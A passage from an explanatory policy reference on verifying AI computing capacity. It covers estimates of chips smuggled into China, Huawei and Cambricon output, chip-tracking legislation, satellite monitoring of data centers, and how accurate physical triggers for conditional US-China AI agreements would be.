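A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on the undiscovered cases. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China. That is about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that allegations are 80 percent accurate, which lowers the figure to 153,000. It also assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling:

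153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

If investigators had detected 10 percent of the chips, the estimate would be about 1.5 million, and if they had detected 80 percent, it would be 190,000. Epoch AI's own simulation gives a similar range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, about a third.

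The second estimate begins with resale inside China. Selling these chips isn't illegal there, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of vendors by a range for each vendor's annual sales, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting estimate is 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e, with a median of 700,000.

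The two medians are close, which supports the estimate, but the evidence for both probably includes some of the same chips. Averaging the two sets of simulated results makes extremes rarer, so the final interval is narrower than either original interval. If both estimates share a mistake, the true uncertainty is wider than the final interval.

Earlier estimates are similar but add little independent support. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure to reach 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on the same work.

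Documented smuggling cases account for 282,000 H100e, about 43 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling. Investigators found these chips through informants, reporters, corporate records and inspections, not by subtracting located chips from world sales. A comparison of world totals would have missed the smuggling, because the median estimate is smaller than Epoch AI's mistake about Trainium2.

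### Procurement records, trade records and inspections

Some diverted chips appear in public documents. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

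The shipments were small, averaging $268,000 each. That is about what one server with eight H100s cost in 2023, so all 50 may have held only about 400 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips listed in the documents.

The records are more useful for showing how the trade works. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes sellers putting a few GPUs in large contracts for many products, which makes the GPUs harder for American regulators to notice. One buyer, a state institute under China's industry ministry, got four A100s for a communications platform through a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. In earlier work with The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers with restricted Nvidia chips from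 Taiwan.

A smuggler can learn from such reports and stop naming the chips. The Information reported in December 2024 that some buyers had also tried to mislead inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers they had bought and attaching them to other machines. An inspector who checked only the labels would have counted the diverted servers as present. In another case on Epoch AI's list, a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia insisted on an inspection to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

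American officials have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, as Reuters reported in August 2025. A tracker is good evidence of where one box went, but officials have to suspect the shipment before it leaves.

### Chips made in China

Export records don't cover chips that Chinese companies make for Chinese customers. Huawei, the largest producer, doesn't publish how many it makes, so Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, whose estimates differ widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. The investment firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The U.S. Commerce Department put the total for all Ascend chips at 200,000.

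Epoch AI estimated Huawei's total for the year at 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000, using figures close to those of SemiAnalysis because they were the most detailed. The Commerce Department's figure would put the total at no more than about 155,000, even if every chip were a 910C. The Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would exclude those containing the TSMC processor silicon or high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had until recently imported. Epoch AI's interval is still much narrower than the range of its sources' estimates.

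Cambricon's sales are easier to count because the company is listed in Shanghai and publishes them. Its annual report says it sold 117,436 chips in 2025 across all product lines. Epoch AI estimated from revenue that about 7,200 of these were small, cheap chips for devices, which leaves about 110,000 of the Siyuan 590, its data center chip. Each has about a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so the year's sales come to less than 30,000 H100 equivalents. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026.

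The next table combines Epoch AI's estimates for China through the end of 2025.

| Source of chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, legal sales since 2022 | 400,000 | Company revenue |
| Huawei, 2024 and 2025 | 710,000 | Outside analysts |
| Cambricon, 2024 and 2025 | 35,000 | Annual reports |
| Smuggled, 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | Allegations and resale market |

Only the first and third rows, about a quarter of the total, come from company accounts. The table also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

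### Tracking where chips are

Being able to check a chip's location remotely would remove much of this guesswork. One method is to send the chip a signal from a computer at a known place and time the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the reply returns over fiber in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. That can be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

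At the start of December 2026, no American law required chips to do this. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to check whether a chip has been diverted. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law.

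The requirement is looser than the term "chip tracking" suggests. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic audits, and would give it up to a year to impose them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who writes that she has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. This objection is strong, given what buyers have already done with serial numbers.

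The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said its representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

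Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool verifies which chips a data center has and where they are. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool so that the Commerce Department could audit them, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is under 2 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025.

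A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 16 requires overseas data centers that rent chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Department could learn who is using a cluster in Malaysia, which satellite images and sales figures would not show. Neither the rule nor the bill would give the Department any information about the chips that Huawei and Cambricon sell in China.

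## Can rival states see each other's sites equally well?

Anyone with a modest budget can buy a satellite image of a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia, but the American site usually has much more public documentation. At Colossus 2, a securities filing gave the number of processors in the first group, regulators' emails revealed how many turbines had no permit, and a reporter's thermal drone showed turbines running. A Chinese intelligence officer can find all of this online. An American officer studying Huawei's site at Horinger has satellite images and some company disclosures, but must infer the type of chip.

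| Evidence | American sites | Chinese sites |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Permits, land records, company announcements | National plan for data center clusters, Chinese-language announcements |
| Electrical power | Grid requests, utility cases, air permits, cooling plant | Cooling plant; substations often indoors |
| Chips | Securities filings, executives' statements, sales data | Company disclosures, outside analysts' estimates of output |
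| National total | Analysts' sums from sales data | Official totals in exaflops, analysts' estimates |

Indoor substations prevent the kind of visual comparison that helped an analyst estimate the grid power at Colossus. But a covered substation isn't in itself a sign of concealment. The Federation of American Scientists notes that builders also put transformers indoors to reduce noise.

### What China publishes

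China's central government publishes where it wants large data centers to go. In February 2022 it launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a program to process data from the developed east in the rural west, where renewable energy is plentiful and the climate is cooler. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for an Estonian defense institute, describes the program's eight regional hubs and ten data center clusters. The clusters include Horinger and, near Beijing, Zhangjiakou, where the Federation found a clear image of an Alibaba data center. Foreign analysts can use the plan to decide where to search first.

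A 2023 Chinese policy calls for 60 percent of new computing capacity to go into the hubs, which leaves up to 40 percent for the rest of the country. A large data center in a cluster also isn't necessarily an AI site. Hanso reports that in 2023 China had 633 large and very large data centers, but only 60 "intelligent computing centers", the official term for data centers built around AI chips.

Local governments sometimes reveal what a cluster does. Hanso cites an announcement by the data bureau of Wuhu, a city in Anhui province, that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had gone into service there. This is evidence of inference at Wuhu, but not of where DeepSeek trained the model. Tender notices can also name chips, as C4ADS found when it searched Chinese procurement records, but sellers have learned to hide the chips in larger contracts.

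The broadest public list of Chinese sites is *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), published by Strider, a company that sells intelligence drawn from open sources, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit that promotes competition with China in technology. It identifies 207 AI data centers with Chinese owners, 106 operating and 101 only announced. Two are abroad, in Jakarta and in Pasig, Philippines. Within China, every province-level region except Tibet has at least one.

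Strider searched for Chinese terms meaning "intelligence computing center" and "supercomputing center", then looked for each site's address, status, capacity and owners. The list therefore includes only sites that Chinese organizations chose to announce, and it is probably missing some of those. An analyst at an institute linked to China's industry ministry counted more than 250 AI centers finished or under construction by mid-2024, and Strider accepted announcements until March 2025.

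Epoch AI's directory concentrates on the largest sites. It listed 75 in North America, Europe and Asia in August 2026 and 99 by the end of November. The project began with American sites, and the Federation still describes it as tracking construction within the United States. Comparing Strider's 207 Chinese sites with the number of American sites in Epoch's directory would therefore be badly misleading.

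Most of Strider's sites are probably small. The researchers found more than 750 exaflops of announced or operating capacity at 184 of them, an average of about 4 exaflops each. One exaflop is a quintillion (10^18) calculations a second. If the figures refer to 16-bit calculations, which are common in AI work, the average site has roughly the computing power of 4,100 H100s. Horinger has about 20 times as much by Epoch AI's estimate, and Colossus 2 has about 360 times as much. An average site would also fall below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten say satellite detection is reliable.

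Strider and SCSP conclude from the 750 exaflops that China would exceed its official target of 105 exaflops of AI computing by 2025. They may be right, but the total includes sites that had only been announced.

### Why the official total can't be converted

China also publishes a national total for computing capacity, which the United States doesn't. In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported a figure of 1,882 exaflops. The number of H100s this equals depends on the precision of the calculations, because a chip runs much faster at low precision than at high precision.

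| Number format | Peak speed of one H100 (quadrillion operations a second) | H100s needed for 1,882 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.98 | 950,000 |
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 1.9 million |
| 32-bit | 0.067 | 28 million |

The highest answer is 30 times the lowest. AI chips alone could not account for the 32-bit answer, because the main designers had sold only about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Yet Hanso gives 32-bit as the format for China's earlier target of 300 exaflops by 2025.

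The earlier official totals also included ordinary computing. Chinese policy divides capacity into general computing on standard processors, "intelligent" computing on AI chips, and supercomputing. AI chips supplied 22.8 percent of the total at the end of 2022, according to a government-linked academy that Strider and SCSP cite. The same academy put the total at 246 exaflops in June 2024. A rise to 1,882 exaflops in 22 months would be more than sevenfold, so the newer figure may well use a different format or count different machines.

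The 16-bit answer, 1.9 million H100s, is close to the 1.8 million H100e total of Epoch AI's estimates for legal, domestic and smuggled chips in China. This is weak support for either number, because the total includes 660,000 smuggled chips and it's unclear whether Chinese officials would count those. Other chips also have a different ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed than the H100, so even a total with a stated format would need a breakdown by chip model to be converted.

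### Who controls the satellite images

Images are more evenly available than documents. Among the main sellers, Planet Labs and Vantor are American, and Airbus, which took most of the pictures in the Federation's study, is European. Chinese companies are at least as well equipped. *Gold Rush* (Bingen, Gauthier and Chang, 2024) ranked the world's commercial imaging satellites in 11 categories, and Chinese systems came first in five and American systems in four. China's SuperView Neo-1 led in high-resolution imaging, combining 30-centimeter images with the largest daily capacity. Jilin-1, with more than 100 satellites, could return to the same place most often.

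The ranking relies on public specifications, and its researchers didn't contact the Chinese operators, so the exact order is uncertain. The order hardly matters for watching a data center, because both countries have private companies that can count the fans on its roof, and the ranking leaves out government satellites.

Governments can restrict what satellite imaging companies sell. Since 1992, American law has required operators to hold a license from the Commerce Department. The rules once limited both the sharpness of images and the speed of delivery to foreign customers (O'Connor and Curlee, *Eyes Wide Open*, 2024). Most of those limits had expired by 2023 because foreign competitors were catching up. The 1992 law also entitles any government to buy American companies' images of its own territory on reasonable commercial terms, subject to American security interests, so China could ask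 to buy the images that an American analyst had used against it.

The war between the United States and Iran showed how quickly access can change. In March 2026 Planet Labs began delaying the release of its Middle East images by 14 days. On April 5 it told customers that, at the American government's request, it would indefinitely withhold all images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region taken since March 9. In *'It probably will start a precedent'* (2026), a Space.com article, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies space security, says this appears to be the first time images of such a large region have been cut off. Vantor imposed similar limits but attributed them to its own policies.

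The limits eased unevenly. In July Planet reopened images of nearly 800 sites in Iran but kept restrictions on most of the region, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying the BBC. Apollo Mapping, the American reseller that supplied some of Epoch AI's images, told customers in October that the closed zones had "shrunk significantly" and that some places in Europe and North America had been affected (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, 2026). A month later, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarized a New York Times opinion video that describes restrictions across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Apollo's notice is the better guide to what customers could buy that autumn, because Apollo sells the images, but it doesn't list the zones that remained closed.

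These companies' restrictions covered a region where data centers are being built, though none of the companies was trying to hide them. The Federation's study of the Ajman site in the United Arab Emirates used images from 2024 and 2025. An analyst continuing it in April 2026 could not have bought new images from Planet and would have had to rely on whatever other suppliers still sold.

American officials and members of Congress said they feared that Iran would use commercial images to find American forces, which is a reasonable concern in wartime. But Planet's images had also shown the damage from a strike on an Iranian school, and other images revealed more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. A government that is party to an AI agreement would likewise have both security and political reasons to restrict images, and the United States could do so by asking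 companies that depend heavily on its contracts to withhold them. According to Abdel-Ghani, the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold such contracts.

The Chinese government could presumably make similar requests of Chinese operators. Neither government can easily stop the other country's companies from taking pictures, so a restriction in one country mainly hurts people who buy from that country's suppliers. Experts warned that the American limits could send customers to Chinese competitors. Airbus images and the free European Sentinel images are useful to independent monitors partly because neither the United States nor China licenses the satellites.

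### The risk of publishing exact locations

Public directories give the position of individual buildings, and the Federation prints coordinates to a hundredth of an arcsecond, about 30 centimeters on the ground. Whether this is dangerous depends on who might attack a data center and what they already know.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to a decisive lead in AI would threaten its rivals' security, giving them reason to sabotage its project first. Sabotage could range from a cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data center. If every state expects this, none should risk an open bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with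 nuclear deterrence.

On this argument, publishing the locations of training clusters makes sabotage easier, but it may also make the threat of sabotage more credible and so deter the race that would provoke it. This deterrence works only if rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Thermal images can't distinguish training from inference, so a state might strike a site that was only answering users' questions.

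In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power, and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). In September Amazon said it couldn't restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three or more data zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

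In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's September statement doesn't confirm this, because the facility might have been beyond repair since March. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) attributes the loss to the drone strikes in March.

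These strikes show that a state will attack commercial data centers in a war. They are poor evidence for the theory of Hendrycks and his co-authors, because AWS hosts websites, business software and government services, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop a training run.

The drone strikes also suggest that secrecy offers little protection from a state. Amazon doesn't normally disclose how many data centers it has, and tells the public only which regions they are in, yet Iranian drones hit two of them. It is not publicly known how Iran located the buildings. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that such facilities are massive and hard to hide.

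The case for publishing is strongest where the feared attacker is a major power, because China and the United States have better satellites than any public researcher. Delaying an image's release by 14 days can protect troops who will have moved by the time it appears, but it doesn't protect a data center that took 16 months to build and will stay in the same place for decades.

The argument is weaker for attackers without satellites, such as armed groups or lone saboteurs. A free directory saves them real work, especially when it marks the substation, generators and cooling plant on the image. Publishers could reduce that risk by giving only a site's total capacity and general location, and sharing the marked images only with people who want to check the estimate. Fewer outsiders would then check it.

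### Public evidence between rivals

Rival governments could have reasons to prefer public data to secret intelligence. A state that accuses its rival on the basis of intelligence must either ask the rival to take its word or reveal how good its satellites and informants are. Commercial images avoid this problem. O'Connor and Curlee point out that the American government can buy a commercial image of something its own satellites have already found, which gives it an unclassified picture to show other countries. They think such images may be more useful than secret ones for work with allies.

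Rival states should also be able to examine the same site. If Washington claimed that a building in Gansu had new cooling equipment, Beijing could order a satellite image of it from Airbus, and so could a third country. Officials would still argue about what the equipment meant, because images can be misread. Epoch AI's own analysts, for example, confused condensers with cooling towers.

Unequal public records could make both sides refuse an agreement. If any public evidence counted, a lawsuit in Mississippi or a careless line in an American securities filing might expose an American company, while a Chinese company with no such lawsuits or filings would face only satellite images. American negotiators could fairly call this one-sided. Estimates for Chinese sites would also be less certain, because outsiders know less about the chips inside.

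Chinese officials would have their own objection, because American organizations produce most of the public estimates. Epoch AI, the Federation, Strider and C4ADS are all based in the United States, and Strider and SCSP openly say they aim to strengthen America against China. The US government also has influence over Planet and Vantor, two of the main image suppliers. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should accept an American researcher's count of Chinese sites based on American images.

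China's AI buildup is also partly visible to the United States. American officials know a great deal about the Nvidia chips that China has bought legally, and they have customs data, indictments and informants on those it has bought illegally. That advantage shrinks as Huawei and Cambricon supply more of China's chips.

The two governments could narrow the difference in visibility by publishing comparable figures for their largest sites. Washington could also narrow it by closing its own records, perhaps on the national security grounds that the Justice Department raised in the Southaven lawsuit. The capacity of American sites would then be nearly as hard for outsiders to estimate as Horinger's.

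## Could a physical signal trigger a conditional agreement?

A conditional agreement has the form "if either side sees X, both sides do Y". It is easier to sign than an immediate limit, because nobody gives anything up until X happens. If X were a physical indicator, such as a data center passing a certain size, the United States and China would have to agree on whether a given site had met it, despite having very different records of each other's sites.

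### Who has proposed conditional agreements

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments for AI in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, a developer whose AI model has a certain dangerous capability must have certain protections in place, and must delay further work if they aren't ready. His main example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to guard such a model against theft by terrorists and release it only in ways that reliably blocked that kind of help.

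People who expect the danger soon and people who doubt it will ever come can both accept a conditional agreement, because the doubters expect to pay for little more than the tests. Karnofsky wrote mostly about voluntary promises by companies, and by 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks of this kind.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, extended the idea to states in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, written shortly after the 2024 US election. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes, which test models, would decide when that point had come. Developers could continue with a general-purpose model if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, say, 0.002 percent a year,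 which the proposal gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops this idea into a fuller treaty. Any model trained with more than an agreed number of operations would be audited, and states would pause those that AI safety institutes judged unacceptably risky. The institutes would set the number. Earlier proposals reviewed in the paper range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations.

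None of these proposals uses a physical indicator as its trigger. Karnofsky's trigger is what a model can do, and the treaty's is a judgment about risk. The treaty uses training computation to select which models to examine.

Governments have not gone nearly as far. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel is a small conditional agreement, because a serious incident creates a duty to notify the other side.

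After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides also pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. None of the terms officials have described ties an obligation to the size of a computing site. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

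Plan A, a more ambitious scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts with a political decision instead of a physical trigger. An American president decides that the situation is out of control, and the United States and China then jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centers that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries then raise at the same rate.

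### What a trigger has to do

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied the reverse problem of when states should relax a limit on AI, but the criteria also apply to triggers. A condition should be accurate, meaning it captures the actual level of risk, and verifiable, meaning everyone can tell when somebody has met it. Finke observes that the two generally trade off, because progress in safety research is hard to measure unambiguously. A count of megawatts is easy to verify but may be a poor measure of risk. Finke would rank accuracy first, national sovereignty second and verifiability third for states that fear AI about as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

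A trigger needs a precise definition. "One gigawatt" could mean IT power or facility power, and a site with one gigawatt of IT power typically has 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts of facility power. The parties would also have to define a site. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb, two campuses 11 km apart count as two sites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that an agreement must list the types of chip it covers, and their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

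The signal also needs to come early. Wasil, Reed and colleagues want a warning before a state has gained a meaningful advantage (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). Finke gives a rough idea of how early. Suppose a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data center for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that members be able to leave the agreement on four months' notice.

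A physical trigger can provide that much warning, but the earliest signs are the least precise. Land clearing at Abilene came 16 months before the first building opened, but at that point nothing on the ground showed how much power the site would use. A finished roof gives about five months' warning by Epoch AI's 150-day rule. The cooling plant, which is the best evidence of how much power a site will use, may arrive even later.

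A false alarm makes both sides carry out Y unnecessarily, and how serious that is depends on what Y is. Stopping work at a 0.8-gigawatt site would idle about $30 billion of buildings and equipment at Epoch AI's flat rate, while a meeting of officials would cost almost nothing.

People would probably also try to game the trigger. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet a condition for relaxing limits, whether or not they respect its purpose, and expects other people to try to keep the limits after the danger has passed. With a trigger that imposes limits, companies would instead try to stay under the threshold, and a state that was falling behind might want it crossed.

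Finally, someone has to decide whether the agreement's condition has been met. Estimates of total facility power at Abilene, based on Epoch AI's six sources, range from 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts. If the threshold had been 1.3 gigawatts, each side could have cited a credible estimate in its favor. Scholefield and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes make the decision. These institutes are independent of AI companies but not of their governments, and China has no single official one, although researchers have identified five Chinese institutions that share the work.

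The parties could limit arguments by agreeing on the method in advance, for example by including a formula in the agreement for converting cooling equipment into megawatts. They could even skip the conversion and make the trigger the observation itself, such as more than 600 air-cooled chillers, which is about a gigawatt's worth at the ratio seen at Colossus 2. That would be very easy to judge, but builders could avoid it by choosing another kind of cooling.

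### Four candidates

The table compares four possible triggers, using error figures from earlier in this reference.

| Trigger | Known errors | Easiest way around it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power at one site | 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4 | Two smaller sites | Satellite images, permits |
| H100e at one site | As above, plus up to 2.6 times at Horinger if the chip type is wrong | Two smaller sites, or new chips in an old building | Images plus company statements |
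| National total | Up to 30 times for China's official figure, depending on number format | Renting chips abroad | Sales data, official statistics |
| Chips delivered | 8 to 15% for Nvidia, 1.8 times for Amazon's Trainium2 | Front companies, smuggling | Company accounts, customs data |

Outsiders can measure IT power better than the other candidate signals, and a Chinese official could check an American site with a purchased image. But IT power doesn't reflect how efficient the chips are. By Epoch AI's estimates, a gigawatt of IT power corresponds to about 1.2 million H100e at Colossus 2 and about 480,000 at Horinger. A Chinese site with Ascend chips like Horinger's would therefore reach a one-gigawatt trigger with about 40 percent of the computing capacity of an American site like Colossus 2.

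A trigger measured in H100e would treat the two countries' chips more equally, but analysts can't identify the chip type from an image. An owner could also replace old chips with new ones in the same building and multiply the site's capacity without changing the equipment outside. The other side would then depend on the owner to report the change.

Splitting a cluster into smaller sites doesn't change a national total. The parties would have to decide whether the total covers chips inside a country's borders or chips that its companies use anywhere. Setting the same threshold for both countries would also affect the United States and China very unequally. Epoch AI estimates that China had about 1.8 million H100e through 2025, out of 20 million sold worldwide, so American companies would cross the threshold long before Chinese ones.

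Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which such an imbalance shapes a deal. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, China threatens war over American AI development, and the two sign an agreement that places most of the monitoring on the United States. A national trigger would work in much the same way in practice. American negotiators would probably resist it, and Chinese ones might too if Y froze both countries at their current size.

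Chip deliveries would give the earliest warning of growth in usable capacity, since Epoch AI usually assumes three months between a chip's sale and its use. Counts of Nvidia's legal sales are fairly accurate, but counts of chips made in China are much less so, with estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differing more than threefold. A trigger based on deliveries would therefore measure one party's growth much more accurately than the other's.

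### The American reporting threshold of 2023

The United States has used a line for single clusters before. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, along with its location. It applied to machines in one data center joined by a fast network. With the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, the line comes to:

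10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100e

The cluster threshold was a trigger because crossing it created an obligation, though only to report to the US government. Scholefield and colleagues note that the same order also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. A cluster at the first threshold would take 33 days to perform that many operations at 35 percent utilization, so the two thresholds applied to efforts of roughly the same scale.

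The definition counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision. At 16-bit precision, the threshold would be about 101,000 H100s. At Nvidia's advertised 8-bit speed, which assumes that the chip can skip half the operations, it would be about 25,000. An international agreement would have to remove this fourfold ambiguity rather than rely on goodwill.

The reporting threshold also became outdated quickly. By August 2024, ten months after the order, the largest single site had about 80,000 H100e. Colossus 2 is now about 29 times the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn whether companies would build clusters just below the threshold or split them between buildings.

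### How often would a trigger be wrong?

Suppose the parties agree that Y begins when an estimate of IT power at any one site exceeds one gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Turning that into error rates takes some assumptions. The calculation below assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, that errors are equally large in proportion at every size of site, and that they follow a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the error has the familiar bell shape. In a bell curve, 80 percent of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

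ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.263

A site with a true IT power of 0.8 gigawatts sets off the trigger wrongly if the estimate is at least 1.25 times too high:

ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 0.263 ≈ 0.85 standard deviations, which happens about 20% of the time

A site with a true IT power of 1.2 gigawatts escapes if the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.2 or more:

ln(1.2 ÷ 1) ÷ 0.263 ≈ 0.69 standard deviations, which happens about 24% of the time

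The next table shows what happens under other rules. The average is a geometric mean, which suits errors that multiply.

| Rule for setting off the trigger | False alarm, true 0.8 GW | Miss, true 1.2 GW | Miss, true 1.5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate above 1 GW | 20% | 24% | 6% |
| One estimate above 1.25 GW | 4% | 56% | 24% |
| Two independent estimates, both above 1 GW | 4% | 43% | 12% |
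| Average of two independent estimates above 1 GW | 11% | 16% | 1% |
| Average of two estimates with partly shared errors above 1 GW | 16% | 21% | 4% |

A margin reduces false alarms but makes the trigger miss more sites over the limit. Raising the required estimate to 1.25 gigawatts nearly eliminates false alarms for 0.8-gigawatt sites, but the trigger then misses more than half of 1.2-gigawatt sites. Averaging in an estimate from a second source reduces both kinds of error. If both estimates must exceed the line instead, the second source reduces false alarms but increases misses, as a margin does.

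The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, which removes most of the benefit of a second source. Correlated errors are a realistic worry because two analysts who count the same fans in the same picture will tend to make the same mistake. A useful second source would be of a different kind, such as a chip count or a utility's figure for the site's power.

The percentages depend only on ratios, so they are the same for a two-gigawatt line and sites of 1.6 and 2.4 gigawatts. The higher line matters because Colossus 2 and probably New Carlisle would immediately set off a one-gigawatt trigger agreed today. Even if Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin reaches its projected 2,263 megawatts in 2028, a single estimate of its power would have about a one in three chance of falling below two gigawatts.

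The example is also too optimistic in some ways. If an agreement covers "any site", an error at one site is enough to cause a false alarm. With five sites at 0.8 gigawatts and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 67 percent. A lognormal curve also accounts only for ordinary errors in sizing the cooling plant, not for misidentified equipment. Epoch AI's analysts mistook condensers for cooling towers at Fairwater in Wisconsin, and their early estimate of 1.5 gigawatts would have far exceeded a one-gigawatt trigger.

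If a site is still growing, a wrong estimate mostly makes the trigger go off too early or too late. The record for IT power at one site doubles every ten months, so an error of a factor of 1.4 corresponds to about five months of growth at the frontier. Epoch AI's errors would be acceptable for an agreement that could tolerate a trigger five months early or late. A five-month error would be harder to accept if the leading country were only about seven months ahead, which is the gap Finke assumes between American and Chinese models.

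### Building around the line

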